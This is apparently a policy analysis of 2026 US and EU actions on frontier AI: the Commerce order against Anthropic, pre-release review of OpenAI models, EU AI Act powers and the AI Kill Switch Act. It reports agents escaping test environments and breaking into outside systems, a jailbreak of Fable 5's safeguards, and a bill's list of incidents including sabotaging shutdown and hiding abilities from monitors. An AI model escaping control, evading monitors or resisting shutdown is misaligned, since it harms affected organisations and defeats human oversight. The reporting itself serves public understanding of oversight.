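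The joint-research commitment has no counterpart in the letter, and Anthropic did not say how much computing power it would provide. The early-access commitment applies to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, but Anthropic did not say who decides which models qualify. Anthropic acknowledged that some of the commitments reflected work it was already doing, including nearly two years of testing with government partners. The government expanded an existing relationship and gained a threat it could use to make Anthropic maintain it.

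### Bargaining power

The government could wait longer than Anthropic, which had filed confidentially for an initial public offering a few weeks before the order, after a funding round in May valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that officials might switch off the company's models at any time, could have obstructed the offering. Investors would find it hard to value a company whose best product could be withdrawn so suddenly.

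Customers were also leaving. Axios reported that developers' automated work froze mid-task when Fable 5 went offline, and that companies hurried to replace it with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* quotes a court filing by Legion LegalTech, the software company that sued over the order, which said that "each day the directive remains in force" disrupted its product and sidelined its engineers. Legion had reason to stress the harm, since it was asking for urgent relief after only three days with the model.

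Losing customers hurt Anthropic most, but it also gave the administration a reason to settle. Some American customers were switching to Chinese suppliers because of an order meant to keep American technology from China. When the first restrictions ended, a Commerce spokesman stressed how quickly the department had worked to keep the United States "the global leader in AI".

Anthropic had other advantages. Federal agencies wanted to use its models, and allied governments resented losing access. The order's legal basis was new and disputed, and Legion's lawsuit of 23 June meant a judge might soon examine it. The order also drew criticism from left and right. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, was "appalled", and the centre-right R Street Institute called the controls "a bad idea applied badly", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic heads to Washington for crisis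 talks*. Four House members had asked Lutnick to answer questions about the order by 26 June, the day he signed the first letter, though there is no evidence that the deadline influenced him.

Security professionals also applied pressure. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised the experts' open letter of 14 June, which grew from more than 80 signatories to nearly 150 within two days, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the jailbreak had only enabled a secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability, SC Media reported. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research".

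The letter made the order more embarrassing to defend, but it is unclear whether it changed any official's mind. Lutnick did not concede the letter's argument in either of his own letters. He credited Anthropic's cooperation instead, which let him lift the controls without admitting that imposing them was a mistake.

Direct lobbying probably did more to restore access. Brown held several conversations with Lutnick and Cairncross and was "instrumental in patching up the relationship", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Lutnick addressed both letters to Brown rather than Amodei, whom officials blamed for the confrontation of 12 June.

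### Why Anthropic sued the Pentagon but not the Commerce Department

Anthropic had shown it was willing to sue the government. After it refused to lift its contract's limits on military use of Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that the company was a supply-chain risk, and made the designation on 3 March, according to Gulf Times. Within a week Anthropic had filed two lawsuits, in a federal court in California and in the D.C. Circuit. It alleged that the government had punished it for its views on AI safety and applied the law on supply-chain risks too broadly, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026).

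The Pentagon had used two statutes, so there were two lawsuits. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in one in August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in the other in September. The designation upheld in September bars the military and its contractors from using Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the two-to-one majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested, and the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract terms, not Anthropic's support for regulation. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that "a contractor's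 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant Anthropic's request for a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling remains in effect.

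Anthropic had clear reason to obey the June order, because violations carried criminal penalties. It could have sued while obeying, as it had done with other government action it disputed, but it left the lawsuit to Legion.

The best explanation is probably what each department wanted. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up limits on the use of its model that the company treated as a matter of principle. Commerce wanted stronger safeguards and more government testing, which Anthropic already said it supported. Anthropic could give Commerce most of what it asked for and still say that the order had been wrong.

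Negotiation was also faster than suing. Lin ruled more than five months after Anthropic sued, while the talks with Commerce took less than three weeks. A lawsuit over the order would have been hard to win, because Congress has largely shielded export-control decisions from judicial review. The D.C. Circuit's September opinion came too late to affect Anthropic's choice, but it shows the risk of going to court, since the majority left it to the president and the defense secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

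A lawsuit by Anthropic might also have ended the talks just as officials were offering a way to get the restrictions lifted. Legion's case put the legal question before a judge anyway, without harming Anthropic's relations with Lutnick. But no judge has ruled on the order, so the next developer to receive such a letter will know no more about its rights than Anthropic did.

### A repaired weakness or a way out

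On one reading, the system worked. Amazon found a gap in Fable 5's protection, and the government insisted that Anthropic close it. Anthropic built a specific fix, government researchers tested it, and officials restored access to the better-protected model in stages, starting with the users they knew best. If the NSA had classified evidence that the method of exploiting the gap could reach Mythos's more dangerous abilities, the fix may have mattered more than the public record suggests.

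The other reading is that both sides needed to end an order that had little justification. Officials had reportedly demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, then accepted a classifier that, by Anthropic's own account, still lets a few attempts through. In June, Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would obtain the models. Yet Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide and announced no checks on their identity or nationality. A foreign officer with a false name could presumably open an account in July as easily as in early June. If that risk had been unacceptable, a filter against one technique was a weak response.

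Bove observes that the settlement largely restored the situation from before the order. The government could still claim a new classifier and a list of commitments as gains, and Anthropic got its products back without conceding that the jailbreak was serious.

The evidence fits the second reading better. The classifier was a small improvement, and Anthropic could probably have built it with Fable 5 still online, as it does when responding to other jailbreaks. The company changed more in how it dealt with officials. When Axios asked Lutnick in early September whether he trusted Amodei, he answered, "We trust Anthropic", and added that the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side". He was judging the company's cooperation, which can improve without its model becoming any safer.

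Chatham House argues that the reversal was "not a win for security", because unpredictable policy confuses markets and deters investors. Commerce could answer part of that criticism by publishing CAISI's results for both sets of safeguards. Those results would show how often Amazon's technique worked before and after the new classifier, and would give other developers some idea of how strong their own safeguards need to be.

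## Pre-release review and requests to hold a model back

The settlement over Fable 5 gave other developers no standard to meet. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days before Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, was supposed to create a regular process for reviewing powerful models before release. But agencies had until 1 August to write the details. OpenAI finished its next model in the meantime, and officials negotiated its release without agreed rules.

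### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, led the work.

Under section 3(a) of the White House order, the agencies measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models are above it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its model scored. The benchmark concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

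Under the framework described in section 3(b), developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as ending at the public launch. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage lasts. If a developer gave the government 30 days and then spent two weeks with partners, the public launch would come more than six weeks after the government received the model. The order also doesn't specify what officials should do if they find a problem on day 30.

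Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but section 5(a) preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export controls. Commerce's June restriction on Anthropic was therefore consistent with the order's wording, though hard to reconcile with its policy. Just Security argues that the disclaimer conceded little, because Trump invoked no statute that would support compulsory preclearance and courts would have blocked any attempt at it. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

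Early review could reveal a model's dangerous abilities while its developer still has time to add safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that reviews could also miss these abilities if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short. It also warns that attackers could target the sensitive information federal agencies collect about models.

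### The May draft

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May at a ceremony with technology executives. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the White House pulled it at the last minute because the president and his senior advisers had concerns and technology executives opposed it. A leaked draft was largely the same as the final order and also made participation voluntary, but it would have given the government access for 90 days instead of 30.

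CSIS interprets the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about hacking and others who feared that delays would help China catch up. The draft's 90-day review would have been a serious burden. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July and launched its successor, GPT-6 Astra, eight weeks later, so a full review of Astra would have had to begin before GPT-5.6 was public.

Developers also cared about who would do the testing. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a policy paper asking for civilian scientists at CAISI to oversee frontier models, but the order gave the NSA the central role (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still supported the order.

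CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice, because most leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. That view was reasonable in early June, before the restriction on Anthropic showed that a company could face restrictions if it disagreed with officials.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, and called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary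 Howard Lutnick spoke to Altman the same day and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, hours before Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 to some customers. About 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name, received GPT-5.6 at first, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

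Accounts of how OpenAI and officials chose the customers differ in emphasis. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. In its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI told Fortune that it supplied names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. That feedback would amount to approval if OpenAI would not serve a customer that officials objected to.

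OpenAI complied but objected. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It said it was accepting the limits for a short time because that was the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework had not required it to hold the model back. Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was below the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. In tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI wrote that uncertainty about such tests was one reason for a "phased release", which makes the limits sound partly like its own choice. But Altman called the limited preview "bad news" on social media and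 said OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

The preview also restricted Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI described as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Terra had improved at some hacking tasks, so officials may have had a reason to test it too. But restricting Terra probably denied attackers less than restricting Sol did.

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release all three models generally, and it did so on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He did not say what the changes were, so outsiders can't tell whether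 the delay made the models safer.

OpenAI and the White House described the end of the delay differently. Smillie writes that OpenAI said it had a green light from government leaders. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The official was right about the law, but in practice OpenAI had changed its launch plans at the government's request and waited until officials were satisfied.

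### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, but the White House decided not to publish it. Constantin (2026) noted in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the order did not require this, since Trump had classified the benchmarking process but not the framework.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). On 4 August, officials showed the final version to staff from those companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even those companies were largely relying on memory, according to Axios. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown.

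What the public knows comes mainly from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios and Fortune.

| Subject | What sources describe | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | How officials define either term |
| Timing | Up to 30 days of access to a version as close to launch as possible | What happens if officials want more time |
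| Security | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whether a developer must stop its own staff from using the model |
| Reviewers | Officials from several offices | Who has the final say |
| Trusted partners | Early access to covered models | How officials and developers choose them, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| Refusal | Participation is voluntary | Whether officials would respond in some other way |

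One source told Axios that the government's definition of a covered model amounts to telling developers that they will know when they are making one. That may be enough for OpenAI, whose staff talk to officials regularly, but a smaller company could be well into development before it learned that its model was covered.

Asking for a nearly finished model lets officials test roughly what customers will use. But the developer then has little time to make changes, and its staff may have been using the model for months. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the limits on employees' access as a sign that developers would have to restrict internal use during the review. If so, a company that takes part could lose up to a month of work with its best model, in addition to any delay in sales.

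The framework excludes open models. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding them. The exclusion is odd from a safety point of view, because review is most valuable when a mistake can't be undone, and a developer can't recall published weights. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to submit to a voluntary American review. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source said that American companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about.

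Some American developers of open models dislike being left out because, Nolan reports, they fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Semafor reports that companies that officials did not brief may decline to take part because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

Neither the order nor any account of the framework mentions a penalty for declining. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the arrangement soft compliance in Gao Ya's (2026) report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. She says a company has no real room to refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk.

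### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI's next model went through review more easily. In August the company chose to slow the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 2 September Altman called the government's review a "productive process" when Lutnick interviewed him on stage, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

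OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations the next day and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra was more dangerous than Sol by OpenAI's own rating, but its planned preview was shorter.

That does not show that officials had become less strict. OpenAI had told them about Astra's abilities almost a month before launch, which gave them time to test the model while the company was adding safeguards. OpenAI also limited access to the model's most powerful hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Altman had predicted in July that the next review would go more smoothly because the company now understood the process.

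OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, does not mention the government's review, and the executive order does not require developers to disclose one. A launch announcement is therefore poor evidence of whether a model such as Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 went through the same process. Both companies had reason to submit their models, because Google DeepMind has a testing agreement with CAISI and Anthropic promised early access to important new models when it settled with Commerce. These commitments do not show what officials asked for or what the developers changed.

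### The request to withhold models from British testers

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September and attributed it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day.

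A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. If a new model can find flaws in software that US agencies use, those agencies want time to fix the flaws before others can use the model to find them. The official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The British institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June, but the official's statement could still be true if American testers had seen the model first.

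The request also resembles the order in section 3(b), in which the US government receives a covered model before "other trusted partners". If US officials regarded the British institute as such a partner, they were asking the companies to follow the framework. Because the framework is secret, British officials could not check whether it mentions allied governments.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

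The request put American testing first but did not rule out British testing later. If the British institute starts testing only after a model is on sale, customers are likely to have less independent information when they first decide whether to use it. The institute's early work on Fable 5 had let Anthropic warn the public at launch about a possible universal jailbreak, while the public learned of CAISI's findings on that model only through Anthropic's summary.

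The White House used no legal power to stop the companies from giving the institute access, and the institute had no legal power to require it.

### How the June order changed what "voluntary" means

Before 12 June, a company that refused an informal request risked little more than officials' displeasure. Anthropic then declined to take Fable 5 offline when officials first demanded it, and a binding order followed within hours. Developers that receive a request now have to consider what might happen if they refuse.

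OpenAI's preview delayed its wider release by 13 days, and Anthropic's shutdown lasted 18. For a rough estimate, suppose a day offline hurts a company as much as a day of delay. Refusing a request to hold a model back would then hurt the company less, on average, than agreeing, unless the chance of an order were above 13/18, or about 72%. But losing a product that customers already use is much worse than launching one late. If each day offline hurts ten times as much as a day of delay, the break-even chance falls to about 7%.

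Even that probably understates the pressure. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", so a company considering a refusal could not assume that a shutdown would last only 18 days. It would also have to think about criminal penalties, its investors and its government contracts. A government could therefore expect most companies to cooperate even if it rarely issued such an order.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the June order an "implicit threat" to every later frontier model and presents OpenAI's limited preview as evidence that the threat worked. OpenAI had probably noticed what happened to Anthropic, but a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the GPT-5.6 release since before the Anthropic shutdown, so it might have agreed to some delay without the threat.

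Companies also have other reasons to cooperate. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a newsletter essay by hightechir, points out that when the benchmark is classified, a developer must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. Developers that do so also get a say in who receives early access, which is commercially valuable. The essay cites a Council on Foreign Relations assessment that American companies will probably take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later".

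### Is this de facto licensing?

The release of GPT-5.6 comes close to de facto licensing, in which companies wait for an approval that no law requires. OpenAI's own rules allowed it to sell the model, but it gave up its planned launch at the government's request and sold the model widely only after officials had finished their tests. Anthropic's conduct also fits, since it withheld Mythos 5 from its foreign partners after Commerce had withdrawn the legal restriction, and later Mythos 5.1 from British testers.

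However, the description fits only a few companies, because the framework excludes open models, as well as closed models that are well behind the frontier. Even for the leading developers, the evidence comes from a handful of releases over a few months. The clearest test would be a company releasing a covered model over officials' objections. If the company faced no consequences, the White House's claim that companies make the decision would be much more convincing.

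The administration still presents its policy as self-regulation. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary pledge on audits and internal controls at the end of September.

Critics with very different politics object to the framework, and some call it licensing anyway. Adam Thierer of the centre-right R Street Institute called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball, the former Trump official, described it as an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest model with "No law. No process. No oversight."

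The best argument for the arrangement is speed. Congress may need years to pass a law on frontier models, while agencies wrote the framework in 60 days and finished with GPT-5.6 in about two weeks. An informal system can also change as quickly as the models do, whereas a statute with a fixed threshold could soon cover ordinary products or miss new kinds of danger. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos.

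The government also has a good reason to keep its tests secret. If the NSA published them, foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks worry American officials most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. This reason does not extend to the rules for choosing partners or handling disagreements, which need not contain any information about attacks. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep the tests classified and publish a simpler measure of computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether to expect a review.

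Secrecy makes accusations of favouritism hard to prove or disprove. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which officials give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but withhold it from the Democrats, or approve a company in which the president's family has invested while holding up its rival. It offers no evidence that either has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to limit their models in June, which counts against simple favouritism. Their treatment differed, however, because OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic lost products already on sale.

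That difference could reflect how cooperative each company had been, or the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic. Published criteria would help outsiders tell which, and without them even an impartial decision can look like a favour. While officials were reviewing GPT-5.6, the press reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake in the company. Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies".

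Altman has said he supports government testing as long as the process is "understandable, fair and quick". The GPT-5.6 review was fairly quick but harder to understand, since neither the government nor OpenAI explained what the company had to change or what standard the model eventually met.

A company that thinks such a review is unfair has no obvious way to appeal. Someone who is refused an ordinary licence receives a decision, usually with reasons, and can often challenge it in a court or tribunal, but a developer that holds back a model at the White House's request receives no formal decision. If it sued, the government could answer that the company never needed permission and chose to wait.

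## Laws that give an explicit power to stop a model

A statute can name the official who may stop a model, the grounds for doing so and the court that hears an appeal, which gives the developer a formal decision to challenge. The European Union has enforced such a law against general-purpose models since August 2026, and two members of the US Congress have proposed another. US state laws on frontier AI mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

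### The European Union's powers, step by step

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm across the Union. These providers must assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office and usually starts by asking for documents.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may request the technical documentation that providers have to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making the request and before each later step.

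The AI Office has testing powers that CAISI lacks. If the documents are not enough, it can test the model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to demand the model's weights, its source code and any access that the provider's own employees have. It may also make the provider turn off logging that would record what the testers did.

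Article 93 lets the Commission request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers products that customers already have. For a hosted model, either would mean switching off the service in the EU. A recall of published weights would have little practical effect.

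The article lets the Commission demand risk-reduction measures only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but it sets no such condition for a recall, even though a recall is more drastic. Read literally, the article could allow the Commission to order a recall without evaluating the model first. A court would probably still ask whether the recall was proportionate, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law.

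Under *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request for one of these measures can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's other rules for these models, withholding information, or refusing access for an evaluation.

A provider can end a case by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Under the July rules, it can reopen the case if the provider breaks those commitments or the model's risks change significantly.

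### The right to be heard, and the urgent route

Article 94, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives model providers the procedural rights that makers of physical products already have under Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The authority must state the "exact grounds" for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. It must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts, unless the matter is too urgent. In urgent cases, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

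Fines involve a longer procedure. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to answer in up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents cited in the findings, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the rest of the file on confidential terms. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider can also ask the EU courts to annul a restriction, but suing does not automatically suspend it.

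The July rules added a faster route by letting the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show one.

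This EU power most resembles the US order of June, but it applies only when a company appears to have broken the Act, so it would not cover a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule. The power may also be open to challenge, because Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 do not mention interim measures, whereas the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms expressly provide for them. A provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislators had not granted.

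### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed serious incidents. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. EU officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public, according to a report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext.

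The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the heading "Simple request for information", as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission asked about security, safety and copyright, so this was more a survey of the industry than an accusation against any one company.

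In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models' use, but did not name the companies. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

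As of 6 December the Commission had taken only the first step. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. They said the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

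### Does the research exemption cover a test that goes wrong?

Because these incidents happened during testing, lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to them. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

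The companies' better argument rests on paragraph 8. OpenAI and Anthropic develop models to sell, so they can hardly claim that science is their sole purpose. But a security test of an unreleased model seems to be the sort of activity that paragraph 8 excludes. A recital, an explanatory passage that courts use to interpret the Act, extends the exclusion to "product-oriented" testing.

The Commission can reply that providers of systemic-risk models must manage risks throughout a model's life. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that the Act's code of practice describes this duty as including development before a model reaches the market. On this view, paragraph 8 protects the experiment, but a company that plans to sell the model must still have assessed whether it could escape. People familiar with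 the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Pistillo also argues that the Act covers internal deployment unless the model serves only scientific research, but that testing before internal deployment is probably exempt. The Commission would therefore need to know each model's status on the day of the incident. If a model was already on sale in Europe or staff were using it for ordinary work, paragraph 8 would offer much less protection.

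Paragraph 8 also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act does cover. The Act defines this as deliberate testing outside a laboratory to gather data, so a company whose agent escaped onto the internet by accident can say that it never meant to run such a test.

The Commission's position is reasonable, but the text does not settle the matter. Even if the Commission wins, restricting a model would be a poor remedy for this kind of incident. Article 93 lets the Commission keep a model off the European market, but the agents escaped from the developers' own tests. A fine or binding commitments on containment would address the problem more directly.

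### The AI Kill Switch Act

The incidents also prompted a bill in Congress. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had questioned Lutnick about the June order, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

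The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, valued at cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting its affiliates' revenue. A company that built a product on someone else's model could also qualify, but a developer that only published its model's weights would not, because it hosts nothing. The department would have to update these definitions within 90 days and every year thereafter.

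Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
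- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

If the secretary of homeland security determined that such an incident had occurred, the secretary could order the company to take "proportionate" action. The secretary would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and notify users as far as practicable. The department would then verify the shutdown and report to Congress.

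A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the secretary did not respond within five days. The order would stay in force during reconsideration. The company could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The maximum penalty would be $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations, and the department would have to hold a hearing before imposing either. The maximum EU fine for a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, an amount the bill's $20 million daily penalty would reach after 75 days.

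US House records list the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. No vote on it has been reported, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Objections to the bill

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports concern about business continuity. The June shutdown had just cut customers off from a model in the middle of their work. The bill would require the department, when writing its rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and lesser measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. These requirements would not apply to emergency orders, which would only have to be proportionate.

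A built-in way to shut down a model could also be a security risk. An attacker who gained control of it could simultaneously cut off every hospital, bank and software company using the service, which a hostile state might find more useful than stealing data. The danger would be greatest if the government had its own switch connected to every developer's servers, but the bill does not call for one. The secretary would order a shutdown and the company would carry it out, using a capability that any company hosting its own model already has. Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June without any such law.

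Some of the risk would remain because companies would have to maintain a tested, documented way to stop everything quickly. CISA would publish voluntary standards for how to do it. A developer would need to guard that system as carefully as its model weights, but the bill sets no specific security requirements for it.

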